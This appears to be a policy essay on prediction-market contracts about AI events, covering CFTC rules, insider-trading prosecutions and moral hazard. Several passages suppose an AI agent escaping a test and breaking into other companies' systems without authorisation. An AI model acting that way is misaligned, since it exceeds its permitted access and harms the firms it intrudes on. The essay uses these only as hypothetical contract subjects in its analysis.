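The Senate passed Schiff's DEATH BETS Act in November 2026, as The Block reported. To become law, the bill also needs House approval and the president's signature.

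The Act and the CFTC's rule differ mainly in how much discretion they leave the CFTC. Under the Special Rule, an exchange can argue that a contract on war casualties helps insurers and aid agencies, and the CFTC has to weigh that argument. Under a statutory ban, a future chairman who liked prediction markets more, or was under pressure from the industry, could not make an exception.

A total ban on bets about death would also rule out legitimate hedges. A life insurer would lose money in a pandemic and could reasonably want a contract that paid out if deaths rose above a certain number. Even the Act of 1774 allowed people to protect themselves against a loss of this kind, since it let a lender insure his debtor's life.

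For AI, the scope of the ban matters more than the vote. Curtis has described its purpose as stopping people from profiting from terrorism, war or anyone's death. A ban that broad would cover a contract on 100 deaths caused by faulty medical software. A ban limited to killings in war, terrorism or assassination would not cover it, and would mainly write into law what the CFTC already expects to do.

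### Four AI contracts under the new rule

The classifications of AI contracts below are inferences from published accounts of the final rule, not decisions by the CFTC. The entries on sport follow what the agency has indicated.

| Contract pays if | Does it involve a listed activity? | Who could influence the result? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model by a set date | No | A few executives | Exchange may list it, subject to its general duties |
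| A company pauses training | No | A few executives | Exchange may list it, subject to its general duties |
| An AI agent breaks into a company | Probably, as an unlawful act | Engineers, users, outside attackers | Review with an uncertain result |
| An AI system causes deaths | Only for some causes of death | Engineers, users, outside attackers | Depends heavily on the wording |
| A named player gets injured | Yes, gaming | The player and opponents | Probably barred |
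| A player's next action goes a certain way | Yes, gaming | The player | At greater risk of a ban than a match result |

A contract on a model's release date is the simplest case. Launching a model is lawful and has nothing to do with war or terrorism. It isn't gaming either, since companies don't release models for recreation under established rules. The CFTC would therefore never consider the public interest factors, even though one of them is the misuse of confidential information, and dozens of people may know a launch date in advance.

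The new definition of gaming also makes the monthly contracts on which company has the top-ranked model less likely to count as gaming. Under the CFTC's 2023 reasoning, a ranking might have counted as a contest of others, and a bet on it as gaming. In June 2026 the agency wrote that elections and awards such as the Oscars "are contests, not gaming", according to the Miami Herald. A leaderboard based on users' votes for the better answer looks more like an awards vote than a sporting event.

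The list of subjects fits the principle behind it poorly, as a comparison with sport shows. In baseball, a contract on a single pitch worries regulators because one player can decide the outcome, possibly without the rest of the team noticing. One person can change a launch date just as easily, and a chief executive can give many plausible reasons for postponing one. But the CFTC can test the pitch contract against the public interest because baseball is a game, and it can't do the same with the launch contract.

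The CFTC need not ban contracts on AI launches. A committee of 12 people sets US interest rates, and contracts on its decisions are among the most useful that exchanges offer. Its members work under strict limits on their own trading and announce decisions on dates fixed long in advance. An AI company could easily restrict its staff's trading, but it would struggle to fix launch dates that early. If its staff can't trade, a launch contract seems tolerable. The exchange's duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate is a better basis for requiring such a trading ban than the Special Rule.

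A contract on a pause in training gets the same answer at the first step, because a company breaks no law by stopping work. Nobody has to suffer for the contract to pay out. Its weakness is that Kalshi's broad settlement terms could cover what a careful company does in an ordinary week. The CFTC considers vague settlement terms among other factors, but again only for contracts that get past the first step.

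A pause contract might also fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees swaps based on an event at a single issuer of securities if the event directly affects the issuer's finances. A long halt in training just before a share listing could plausibly do so, while a delay of a few days to a minor release probably wouldn't. It would be better to settle which agency has jurisdiction before anyone trades the contract.

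### Is a break-in by an AI agent an unlawful act?

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another company's systems by the end of the quarter. Breaking into computers is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the contract seems to involve "activity that is unlawful under any Federal or State law". But the crime generally requires a person to gain access intentionally. If an agent escapes a test on its own and enters a stranger's server without any engineer intending it, perhaps nobody has committed that crime.

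An exchange could use this to argue that its contract pays out on accidents. The CFTC has two good answers. First, the statute refers to unlawful activity, and an intrusion may break other federal or state laws that don't require the same intent. Second, unless the exchange excluded deliberate attacks, the contract would also pay out if a criminal told an agent to break in. That is plainly a crime, and the contract probably involves crime if its settlement could depend on one.

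The exchange might then reword the contract to pay if a company *publishes a report* admitting that its agent broke in, since publishing reports is legal. The CFTC would presumably reject this, because the same rewording would permit a contract on whether a newspaper reports an assassination. A contract on whether prosecutors *charge* an AI company is harder to classify. Many crimes never lead to charges, and the contract would pay on the prosecutors' decision to bring them, which is lawful. On the narrow meaning of "involve", it may well fall outside the Special Rule.

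If the original contract goes to the second step, there is a reasonable case for it. A firm that would lose $10,000 from a breach could buy protection, and its loss would be much easier to calculate than the effects of an election. Other customers could also take a rising price as a warning. But the AI company may be the only one that knows about the breach, which would give it a lot of control over whether the contract settled correctly. Some employees would know valuable secrets, and a few might be able to cause a breach. The exchange would also have to judge technical evidence about what an agent did and whether it had permission.

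The CFTC has said it expects to reject nearly all contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, but it has apparently said nothing similar about unlawful acts in general, so its decision on this contract is hard to predict. The contract would have a better chance of approval if it paid out when independent investigators confirmed more than 20 such break-ins across the industry in a year. An engineer who caused one more would then change the payout only if the count already stood at 20. PAM's designers used totals for a similar reason. This version would give less warning about any particular company, so the exchange would lose some of the information that justified the contract.

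### Deaths caused by an AI system

The statute's list doesn't include death. If a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose and patients die, that is neither war nor terrorism, and it may not be a crime. A contract that paid only on such accidents could fall outside the list, and the Special Rule would then give the CFTC no way to ban it.

A contract on any 100 deaths caused by AI is more likely to come under review because it would pay out even if the deaths resulted from an autonomous weapon in a war or a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot. An exchange could fix this by excluding deaths from war, terrorism and crime. The contract would then cover innocent people dying in accidents, and the exchange would have a better legal argument for listing it.

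This seems backwards. Someone who objects to bets on death has no reason to object less when the victims are hospital patients. The CFTC could add AI deaths to the list by regulation, but only as an activity "similar" to the others, and it isn't obvious that a dosing error is similar to an assassination. For now, the main barrier is probably the exchanges' own policies, such as Kalshi's refusal to list contracts directly tied to death. An exchange can drop its policy at any time, so a statute would make more difference for contracts on AI deaths than for any other AI contract.

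### Too much trust in one regulator

Schiff has accused Selig of "blind devotion to industry interests" and promised to try to overturn the December rule in Congress, where he would need enough votes to override a presidential veto. Apart from any concern about Selig, critics have good reason to worry about the agency's discretion. In May 2024 a majority of the CFTC wanted to ban contracts on elections, awards and games as a class, but the agency abandoned the idea in February 2026, even though Congress had not changed the Special Rule in between.

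Delay also favours the exchange, because a contract may stay listed if the commissioners issue no order in time. The CFTC must start any review within 10 days of the listing. It sends its concerns by day 15, the exchange can answer by day 30, staff may make a recommendation by day 60, and the commissioners have until day 90 to issue an order. Only the exchange can ask for or agree to an extension.

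Many AI contracts close before a 90-day review would end. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on 1 January that pays if an AI agent breaks into a company by the end of the month. If the review begins on 11 January, the exchange has until about 10 February to answer the CFTC's concerns. By then the contract has closed and the winner has been paid. A decision in April might still prevent the exchange from listing a similar contract, but it would come too late for anyone harmed by the first one. The 2011 regulation allowed the CFTC to ask for a suspension of trading during a review, and without a power like that, the process is too slow for contracts that last a month.

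Ilya Beylin, a law professor, had a more basic objection to the June proposal. Cross, in *CFTC's Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps*, reports that he thought the CFTC's main omission was the harm people suffer from gambling on derivatives exchanges. He also thought that making bans depend on Commission review was "bad for America". The agency's December proposals on advertising and bonuses partly address the first complaint but not the second, since a contract the CFTC doesn't review will remain on sale.

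Lists of forbidden contracts go out of date, which is a fair argument for giving the agency discretion instead. Congress wasn't thinking about AI agents that break into companies in 2010, so a list written then would have missed them. But the Special Rule has the same problem, because the agency can use its discretion only after someone has matched a new kind of event to a category that Congress wrote in 2010.

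### Bans and offshore exchanges

Supporters of prediction markets complain that bans send people to exchanges that American regulators can't supervise. When the CFTC proposed its ban in 2024, Brian Quintenz, a former commissioner, told CoinDesk that the agency was pushing people who needed to manage risk to "offshore and unregulated venues". He was hardly neutral, since he then worked for a16z Crypto, an investor in digital assets. But the Special Rule does apply only to exchanges registered with the CFTC. Polymarket's contract on a nuclear detonation appeared in March 2026, even though the rule had been in force for more than 15 years.

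Moving a contract offshore can make some problems worse. The CFTC would not receive the new data on traders' employers. Journalists would still quote the price, as they did when Polymarket posted a 40% chance of an Anthropic pause. A misleading price could therefore reach the American public with even less information about who had traded the contract.

A ban can still do some good even if some people evade it, because an insider can win only what other traders bet. Kalshi's pause contract had attracted about $5,000 in trading by June, too little to tempt many well-paid engineers. Suppose a contract on AI deaths would attract $5 million on a popular American exchange and $200,000 offshore. With the ban, someone who could cause or conceal the deaths would have only 4% as much money to win. The ban would also leave fewer informed traders to correct the price, so the forecast would probably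 get worse. That would be a serious loss for a contract on inflation, but it matters little for a contract on deaths if the regulator can ask a panel of experts instead.

Even a perfect ban on harmful contracts would leave indirect ways to profit from harm. Suppose an engineer learns that her company's AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems, and no exchange is allowed to list contracts on break-ins. She can still bet that the company will pause training, buying 1,000 Yes positions at 13 cents each for $130. When news of the break-in comes out, the price rises to 50 cents before anyone has announced a pause, and she sells for $500, a profit of $370.

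## Does trading by AI company insiders do harm?

The engineer who makes $370 on the pause contract hears about the break-in at the hospital before the people she trades with, but she doesn't cause it. Her trade may harm different people in different ways. Her employer has lost control of a secret, and the other traders have lost money. The leak can also hurt people who never traded, and her colleagues may lose access to information if managers stop trusting staff with it.

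### Suspicious trades at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the article, OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know which contracts the employee traded, for how much, or whether the bets won.

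Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets (cryptocurrency accounts) as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Some concerned the release dates of the video generator Sora and of GPT-5. Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each wallet has bought, but not who owns it. Unusual Whales looked at factors including each account's age, its trading history and the significance of the investment.

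In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and then went inactive, VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports.

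A flagged wallet doesn't necessarily belong to an insider. Suppose 15 insiders and 1,600 outsiders bet on OpenAI contracts through new wallets. A test that catches 80% of the insiders and wrongly flags 3% of the outsiders would flag 12 insiders and 48 outsiders, also a total of 60 wallets. Nobody knows the real numbers. Big launches attract new customers, some of whom have read a rumour, and an analyst who starts from winning bets won't notice the new wallets that lost just as much on a delayed launch. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for 13 newcomers staking that much on the right answer in under two days. The accounts may have belonged to one person, or to several people who had heard the same leak.

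Prosecutors have given a much fuller account of trades on Google's search rankings. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, over bets on which people Google would list as the most searched of 2025. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he looked up the data in an internal tool marked "Google Confidential". Between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he allegedly risked about $2.75 million through an account called AlphaRaccoon and made about $1.2 million.

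*Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets when the internal figures showed the singer D4vd in the lead. But he bet only $5 on D4vd finishing first, when the market price implied a chance barely above zero, according to *NY federal prosecutors charge Google engineer with making roughly $1.2 million* (Scannell, 2026). He bet $613,000 that Pope Leo would not come first and just over $500,000 that Donald Trump wouldn't. A No position on an unlikely winner costs nearly $1 and pays little per dollar, but a trader who already knows the answer can safely bet a large sum on it.

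Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, and no ruling on the motion is on record. He says he was only gambling, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

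### Why some economists welcome insiders

Hanson thinks prediction markets need traders with inside knowledge. "The point of these markets is to get information," he said in *Why Prediction Markets Need Insider Trading* (2026), after an anonymous trader won about $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president. On this view, excluding everyone who knows a launch date from trading on it makes the contract less useful for finding out the date.

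CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) adds that a better forecast benefits people who never trade. If an engineer knows that a launch has been delayed and sells Yes shares until the price falls from 60 cents to 20, a customer who was about to build a product around the new model can change her plans.

Hanson has been more cautious in his academic work. In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007), he accepts that limits on insider trading may encourage people to invest in companies, but worries that they may also discourage companies from experimenting with prediction and decision markets. He looks for rule changes that would allow both the investment and the experimentation. For instance, an AI company could permit its staff to bet in an internal market on whether a model will pass a security test, which would give managers a forecast.

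The information an insider's trade adds to a market price is more useful the longer the news would otherwise have stayed secret. The 13 wallets bet on the launch of OpenAI's browser at most 40 hours beforehand, and that much notice probably helped no one make a better decision. An early market signal of a safety failure that a company planned to hide for six months could be much more valuable. But the suspected insider trades on AI described so far mostly concern product launches, where the public gains least from hearing early.

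Insiders also have a reason to keep the price wrong while they are buying. A trader who knows a launch will happen wants to buy Yes at 30 cents rather than 90, so she will split her order into small ones and tell nobody. The price becomes accurate only to the extent that her trading reveals what she knows.

### The promise to the employer

Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies, according to prosecutors. He published nothing, and Google released its list as planned, but the information still wasn't his to bet with. A cashier who takes $500 from the till on Friday, bets it and puts it back on Monday has likewise misused the shop's money, even if the shop ends up no poorer.

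An AI company can lose more than Google did because a leak about a launch can provoke a competitor, which Google's list couldn't have done. If a rival sees the price of a launch contract jump and moves its own announcement up by two days, the company loses some of the attention it had spent months planning for.

The harm of breaching a duty to an employer disappears if the employer agrees to the trading. If OpenAI told its staff they could bet on its release dates, they would break no promise by doing so, but the people on the other side of their trades would still lose just as much. Someone who objects only to the breach of duty should therefore have no objection to a company trading on its own secrets.

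The promise also has moral limits. An employee who agrees to keep a launch date confidential hasn't agreed to help conceal a danger to the public. If her company hides a serious safety failure, she may be free, perhaps even obliged, to speak about it, but it doesn't follow that she is free to make money from knowing about it.

### Losses to other traders

Prosecutors in the Google case stress that Spagnuolo knew the outcome and his counterparties didn't. A simple model of a dealer shows how much this advantage costs other traders, including those who never trade with an insider.

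Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if a company launches a model this month, and the chance of a launch is 50%. A dealer will sell one contract to any trader who wants to buy, and buy one from any trader who wants to sell. A share *m* of the traders know whether the launch will happen. They buy if it will and sell if it won't. The others don't know and are equally likely to buy or sell.

If the launch is going to happen, all the informed traders buy, and so do half of the others. The chance that the next trader is a buyer is then

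*m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2

If the launch isn't going to happen, only uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. Since the two cases are equally likely, the probability of a launch, given that someone has just bought, is

[(1 + *m*)/2] ÷ [(1 + *m*)/2 + (1 − *m*)/2] = (1 + *m*)/2

because the two terms in the divisor add up to 1. The dealer pays out $1 with this probability on each contract she sells, so to break even she must charge (1 + *m*)/2. By the same reasoning, when someone sells to her the probability of a launch is only (1 − *m*)/2, and she can't pay more than that.

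If 20% of traders know the answer, she sells at $0.60 and buys at $0.40. Without insiders she could do both at $0.50.

Among 1,000 traders, the 200 informed ones each gain 40 cents, either by paying 60 cents for a contract that will pay $1 or by selling for 40 cents a contract that will pay nothing. Together they make $80. The other 800 buy for 60 cents or sell for 40 cents a contract worth 50 cents on average, so they lose an average of 10 cents each, or $80 in total. The dealer breaks even, so the insiders' entire profit comes from the uninformed traders.

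Traders without inside information pay for the wider gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices even on days when no insider trades, because the dealer can't tell who is an insider and quotes everyone the same prices. Polymarket traders who leave standing offers to buy and sell do much the same job, and they have the same reason to widen the gap when they suspect that a launch date has leaked. A small firm that wanted 10,000 contracts as protection against a launch would pay $1,000 more than in a market without insiders.

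The trading does give the public a better forecast. After one purchase, the dealer's estimate of the chance of a launch rises from 50% to 60%. If the launch is coming, more purchases than sales will follow and push the estimate towards 100%. But the traders who pay for this forecast may not be the people who use it.

How bad this is depends on who the uninformed traders are. Someone who bets on AI launches for fun knows that others may be better informed, and Hanson would tell her not to trade unless she has some information herself. The firm that trades to protect itself against a loss has a better complaint, since it doesn't claim to know anything.

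The same formula applies to honest research. Suppose the informed 20% had worked out the launch date by studying chip shipments and job advertisements. The dealer would still quote 60 and 40 cents, and everyone else would still lose 10 cents. Yet hardly anyone wants to ban careful research, which produces a forecast that might not otherwise exist, so losses to other traders can't be the whole case against insiders. Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* describes the central trade-off for regulators as stopping trades on misappropriated information without discouraging the research that keeps prices accurate.

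### What a price gives away

When a secret protects people's lives, a leak can do far more damage than a bad trade. The clearest examples in 2026 were military.

Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, helped plan the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December, staked about $33,034 on 13 Yes bets and made a profit of about $409,881. The contracts paid if, for example, American forces were in Venezuela or Maduro was out of power by the end of January. The department's date for the last bets, 26 January, must be a mistake, because it is more than three weeks after the raid. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) dates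 them to the evening of 2 January.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in New York on 7 December 2026. At a pretrial hearing, his lawyers argued that he could not have known his bets were illegal because nobody had faced such charges before. Judge Margaret Garnett replied that there will always be a first time someone is accused of a crime.

His lawyers also say that he disclosed no classified information. The judge had already addressed a similar argument in October, when she refused to dismiss the case. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), she suggested that he may well have disclosed information through the trades themselves, citing published reports that foreign adversaries routinely search prediction markets for signs of American plans. A Venezuelan officer who saw a new account buying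 Yes would have had at least a reason to increase security, though there is no sign that anyone did.

Other cases are less certain. The Greek news report *ΗΠΑ* (Enikos) says that several accounts allegedly won a total of $1.2 million by betting on the date of military action against Iran hours before the first bombs fell on 28 February. It also carries a Bloomberg report that, according to prosecutors, Van Dyke plans to argue that military personnel commonly trade on confidential information. That might help show he acted in good faith, but it would also suggest that such trading happens more often than it is prosecuted. *It Would Be Neat If Prediction Markets Were 21+* (Gouker and Ramsey, 2026) cites an August Wall Street Journal report that another servicemember and an employee of the accounting firm KPMG were under investigation.

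Prices on AI contracts can leak secrets in the same way, though usually with less at stake. A competitor might learn that a launch is a week away. A leak is more worrying if a company has found a serious security weakness and plans to pause training while fixing it. If an employee buys Yes on the pause, criminals watching the price might guess that the company has a problem and look for the weakness before the company fixes it.

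A price can reveal only a limited amount, since each contract covers one question. Nobody can reconstruct a model or a set of security credentials by watching a price jump from 13 cents to 50. Still, insider trading makes prices more accurate by leaking inside information, so its supporters can't count the accuracy as a benefit and ignore the leak. The leaked information can do good by helping customers and regulators, or harm by helping attackers.

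### Secrecy inside the company

Google told the Associated Press that Spagnuolo had accessed its marketing material through a tool available to all employees. A company that discovers this will probably consider giving fewer people access, which could be the most damaging response for an AI company.

Suppose each person who knows about a planned pause has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trading on it. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them trades is

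1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If only 50 people know, it is about 5%. A manager who worries about headlines has an obvious reason to choose 50.

Restricting access to internal reports because a few employees might bet on them also makes it less likely that someone will notice a danger. Suppose a company has just written a report on an agent that escaped a test, and each reader has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a particular danger. Cutting the readers from 1,000 to 50 reduces the chance that somebody notices it from 63% to 5%. Such restrictions could leave all AI staff working with less information, even though most of them will never place a bet.

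No AI company has said it restricted safety information because of prediction markets, so this harm is still a prediction. Companies already had strong reasons to keep secrets from rivals and journalists, so it would be hard to tell how much secrecy the markets had added. A company can also respond more narrowly, by keeping launch dates to a small group while still circulating incident reports widely.

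### Could a trade warn the public?

A safety researcher might defend her trading by arguing that it could alert outsiders to a dangerous failure her company is hiding. An engineer betting on a browser launch can't make that argument.

However, the available contracts pay on what companies do, not on how dangerous their models are. Suppose a researcher knows that a new model has failed an important safety test, and that her managers have considered a pause and rejected it. Yes on Kalshi's pause contract costs 13 cents. She therefore knows that a pause is less likely than outsiders think, so she can expect to profit by buying No. If she does, the Yes price falls to perhaps 5 cents, and outsiders may well conclude that things are going smoothly at the company.

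To send the opposite signal, she would have to buy Yes, which would lose her money and mislead people about whether a pause was coming. Her trades would send the right signal only if the company had decided to pause, and then it would already be addressing the danger.

An insider trying to raise a safety concern would do better to trade a contract on whether a model had failed a named test, but even an accurate price explains very little. When Yes on an Anthropic pause traded at 40 cents in October, a reader couldn't tell whether the price reflected a failed test, a rumour or one trader's bets. A whistleblower can give the test results to a regulator, who can check them, question her and ask the company for its side. If she is wrong, there is a good chance that somebody will find out before acting.

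Profit also makes the warning less trustworthy. Judge Garnett pointed out that Van Dyke had a financial incentive to keep the Maduro operation secret, because publicity would have destroyed his advantage. A researcher who is still buying contracts has the same incentive to delay a warning. If she publishes the evidence after she finishes buying, people learn of the danger from what she published, and the contracts only earn her money.

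Trading profits could do good if they persuaded frightened insiders to come forward. An award for confirmed reports would do this too, without taking money from other traders or paying for false alarms. US law already offers awards for reporting violations of commodities law, but not for reporting a dangerous AI model.

The researcher could lose her career if she were identified, and trading may be less anonymous than it seems. The FBI traced AlphaRaccoon's cryptocurrency payments, and an investigator who found the researcher's wallet would have evidence that she did something that looks like fraud. She would probably be safer giving the test results to a lawyer, and the public would learn much more.

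### Which fraud rules apply

Securities law has two main theories of insider trading. Under the classical theory, a director who buys shares from one of her company's shareholders while hiding good news breaches a duty she owes him. An OpenAI engineer who buys an event contract from a stranger owes the stranger no such duty, so prosecutors rely on the misappropriation theory, as Cornerstone Research explains. Under this theory, the engineer deceives her employer, the source of the information, by secretly using that information for herself.

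The Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 ban fraud in language that Judge Garnett called an "exact transplant" from securities law. On 26 October 2026 she ruled that the misappropriation theory applies to commodities too. Her reasoning matters for AI companies because the law firm Debevoise had argued in *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) that the charges against Van Dyke could also fit people who trade on confidential corporate information. A month after Van Dyke's indictment, prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud and wire fraud.

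The table shows how the rules used against Van Dyke would apply to AI company staff. The last column is an inference, since no court has yet decided a case about a prediction market contract on AI.

| Rule | What prosecutors need to show | AI company employee |
|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | The contract is a swap or otherwise within the Act, and the trader deceived the source of the information | Probably applies to a launch date that she promised to keep secret |
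| Rules on government information | A federal employee or agent traded on information from the job, or anyone misappropriated federal information to trade | Applies only if the secret belongs to the government, such as the result of a federal test |
| Wire fraud | The trader used fraud to exploit someone else's property | Probably applies to a launch date, less clearly to a safety test |

It is still unsettled which contracts count as swaps. The Act requires the event to be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", as quoted in Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). Van Dyke argued that military action in Venezuela wasn't inherently economic. The government answered that investors in Venezuelan debt and firms tied to the country's oil could hedge with the contracts, and Judge Garnett left the dispute for the trial. The release of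 a major AI model has much clearer commercial consequences than the name of the year's most searched singer, so an AI launch case might be easier for prosecutors than Spagnuolo's.

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each commodities count, but the wire fraud law protects only property. Legal 500 reports that, under an appeals court ruling, a company's confidential business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to that company. A launch date presumably has such value. The case would be harder to make for a failed safety test, since prosecutors would have to argue that the company profits from keeping the public ignorant of the failure.

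The misappropriation theory also does not cover some well-informed people. Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether an online influencer called Clavicular would announce a pregnancy. He has no duty to keep his own news secret, and a friend he tells has no duty to refrain from betting on it. In the AI industry, employees, cloud suppliers and customers with early access will usually have signed confidentiality agreements, but someone who overhears two engineers on a train will not have. A company that bets on its own launch date deceives no employer, though it may break the exchange's rules and could also change the date.

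In the ECGI working paper *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) favor keeping this boundary. They would use existing rules against genuine breaches of confidence and leave lawfully informed traders free to trade. They would rather stop exchanges from listing contracts that tempt people to corrupt the event itself. This division is sensible if the main objection to insiders is the broken promise, but it doesn't help the trader who loses 10 cents to someone with a lawful advantage.

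### What companies and exchanges forbid

After the dismissal, OpenAI said its policies prohibit employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted by Gizmodo and others. Google called the alleged bets "a serious breach of our policies" and put Spagnuolo on leave. It isn't clear how many other AI companies mention prediction markets in their written rules, but Debevoise advises companies to include them in rules for employees and contractors with access to sensitive information.

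AI companies have a legal reason to follow this advice. The CFTC can seek to hold an employer or executive civilly liable for an employee's violation if they failed to act in good faith, for example by supervising badly or ignoring warning signs. An AI company that had read about the 60 wallets and still had no policy on event contracts would have a weak defense.

OpenAI's quoted wording bans the *use* of confidential information, so an employee could still bet on an OpenAI launch and claim that she relied on newspaper reports. The company would have to show what she knew and when to refute her. A flat ban on trading contracts about one's employer is easier to enforce because the company needs to prove only that she traded.

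*Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (2026) reports new exchange restrictions that bar employees from trading contracts tied to their employers, politicians from betting on their own campaigns, and athletes from betting on their own leagues. If Kalshi applies the employee restriction to its pause contract, Anthropic's engineers can't trade it, regardless of what they know. Polymarket has also rewritten its rules to exclude anyone who may have confidential information about an event or could influence it.

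Enforcement is patchy. Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). In April it also fined and suspended three federal candidates who had bet on their own races. Polymarket's executives said Van Dyke's arrest showed how easy it is to catch an insider. Popular Information responds that he was easy to catch because he opened a new account and immediately placed large bets on a narrow set of Maduro contracts. Smaller bets spread over several old accounts would have been much harder to find, though the CFTC's new requirement to collect employers' names should help.

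Small fines won't deter many people if exchanges rarely catch anyone. Suppose an insider can make $16,000, as the wallet that bet on Altman's return did, but has a 10% chance of being caught and losing the profit. She can expect to profit unless the fine is more than $144,000, since 0.9 × $16,000 equals 0.1 × $144,000. Losing a well-paid job at an AI company could easily cost her more than that, so an employer's threat of dismissal probably deters her more than Kalshi's penalties do.

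Bans on trading contracts about one's own employer also miss an obvious trade. An OpenAI engineer who knows that her company will release a much stronger model on Thursday can bet against Anthropic in the monthly contract on the top-ranked model. If the exchange treats that contract as being about Anthropic, the ban doesn't apply to her, even though she is using OpenAI's secret. An AI company could cover such trades by barring its staff from every contract on AI, including those on its rivals.

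## Do the contracts reward causing an AI failure or hiding one?

A contract on AI failures could reward people for causing a failure or for hiding one. An engineer who bets that an AI agent will break into a hospital's systems might be able to cause the break-in, and one who bets against it might be able to keep a break-in quiet until the contract expires. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. An engineer who merely hears about a break-in early can also profit from the news, but without changing anything.

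The same calculation works for causing a failure and for hiding one. Suppose someone holds *Q* contracts that each pay $1, and the chance that they pay is *p*. She expects to collect *p* × *Q*. If she can raise that chance by *d*, she gains on average

(*p* + *d*) × *Q* − *p* × *Q* = *d* × *Q*

She has already paid for the contracts, so their cost no longer matters. She has to weigh *d* × *Q* against the expected penalty, which is her chance of getting caught multiplied by what she would then lose.

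### An engineer and a manager

No exchange is known to list a contract on AI break-ins, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if a newspaper or an AI company reports by 30 September that one of the company's AI agents has broken into another firm. An engineer at the company has bought 20,000 Yes contracts at 5 cents each, for $1,000. She could raise the chance of a reported breach from 5% to 55%, which would increase her expected payout by 0.50 × 20,000 × $1, or $10,000. But she has a 20% chance of getting caught, and the lost earnings, fines and years in prison would then be equivalent to losing $1 million. The expected penalty is $200,000, so she would need more than 400,000 contracts to expect a profit from the crime.

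A manager at the same company holds 20,000 No positions. An AI agent has broken into a firm, and only the company knows. If he does nothing, there is a 90% chance that the news comes out before the deadline. By asking for another legal review, he can cut that to 30%, which raises his chance of collecting from 10% to 70%. His expected gain is 0.60 × $20,000, or $12,000. Legal reviews are ordinary work, so suppose there is only a 2% chance that anyone proves why he wanted this one, in which case he loses $200,000. His expected penalty is $4,000, so the delay is worth $8,000 to him.

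Different numbers would change the answer, but hiding a failure will usually be less risky than causing one, because investigators will look for a deliberate act behind a breach, while a delay in disclosing one needs only a plausible excuse.

The manager's contracts also give him a reason to prevent breaches, which supporters of these markets could count as a benefit. If he could have cut the chance of a breach from 5% to 3% by improving security, doing so would have been worth 0.02 × 20,000, or $400, to him. He gains 30 times as much by hiding a breach that has already happened.

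The price matters more to someone who has not bought anything yet. A person who plans to cause a breach pays 5 cents for a Yes contract worth 55 cents on average. A person who learns of the breach and then buys No, hoping to suppress the news, pays 95 cents for a contract worth 70 cents. So mainly people who already held No when the failure happened have an incentive to conceal it.

Even a manager who can delay the news might do better to sell. If he can find buyers at 95 cents, he will get $19,000 for his 20,000 contracts, compared with the $14,000 he can expect from holding them and delaying the news. Selling would probably be fraud, but it would leave him with no financial reason to hide the breach. In a thin market he won't find those buyers, so he will be left holding contracts that pay only if the public doesn't learn of the breach.

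Thin trading also limits how much anyone can win. The engineer can hold 20,000 Yes positions at 5 cents only if other traders put up $19,000 on No. If they put up only $5,000, about as much as traders had exchanged on Kalshi's pause contract by June, she could get about 5,260 positions, and causing the breach would gain her about $2,600. Her own orders would also push up the price. But this protection could disappear if AI failures became as popular with traders as Anthropic's share listing.

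### Company shares already reward silence

The manager probably also owns shares in his employer. Suppose they are worth $500,000 and news of the breach would cut their value by 4%, or $20,000. If he could reduce the chance of the news ever coming out by 60 percentage points, he would save $12,000 on average, the same amount he gains from his No positions. For well-paid staff, a prediction market may therefore add little to the motive they already have to hide bad news.

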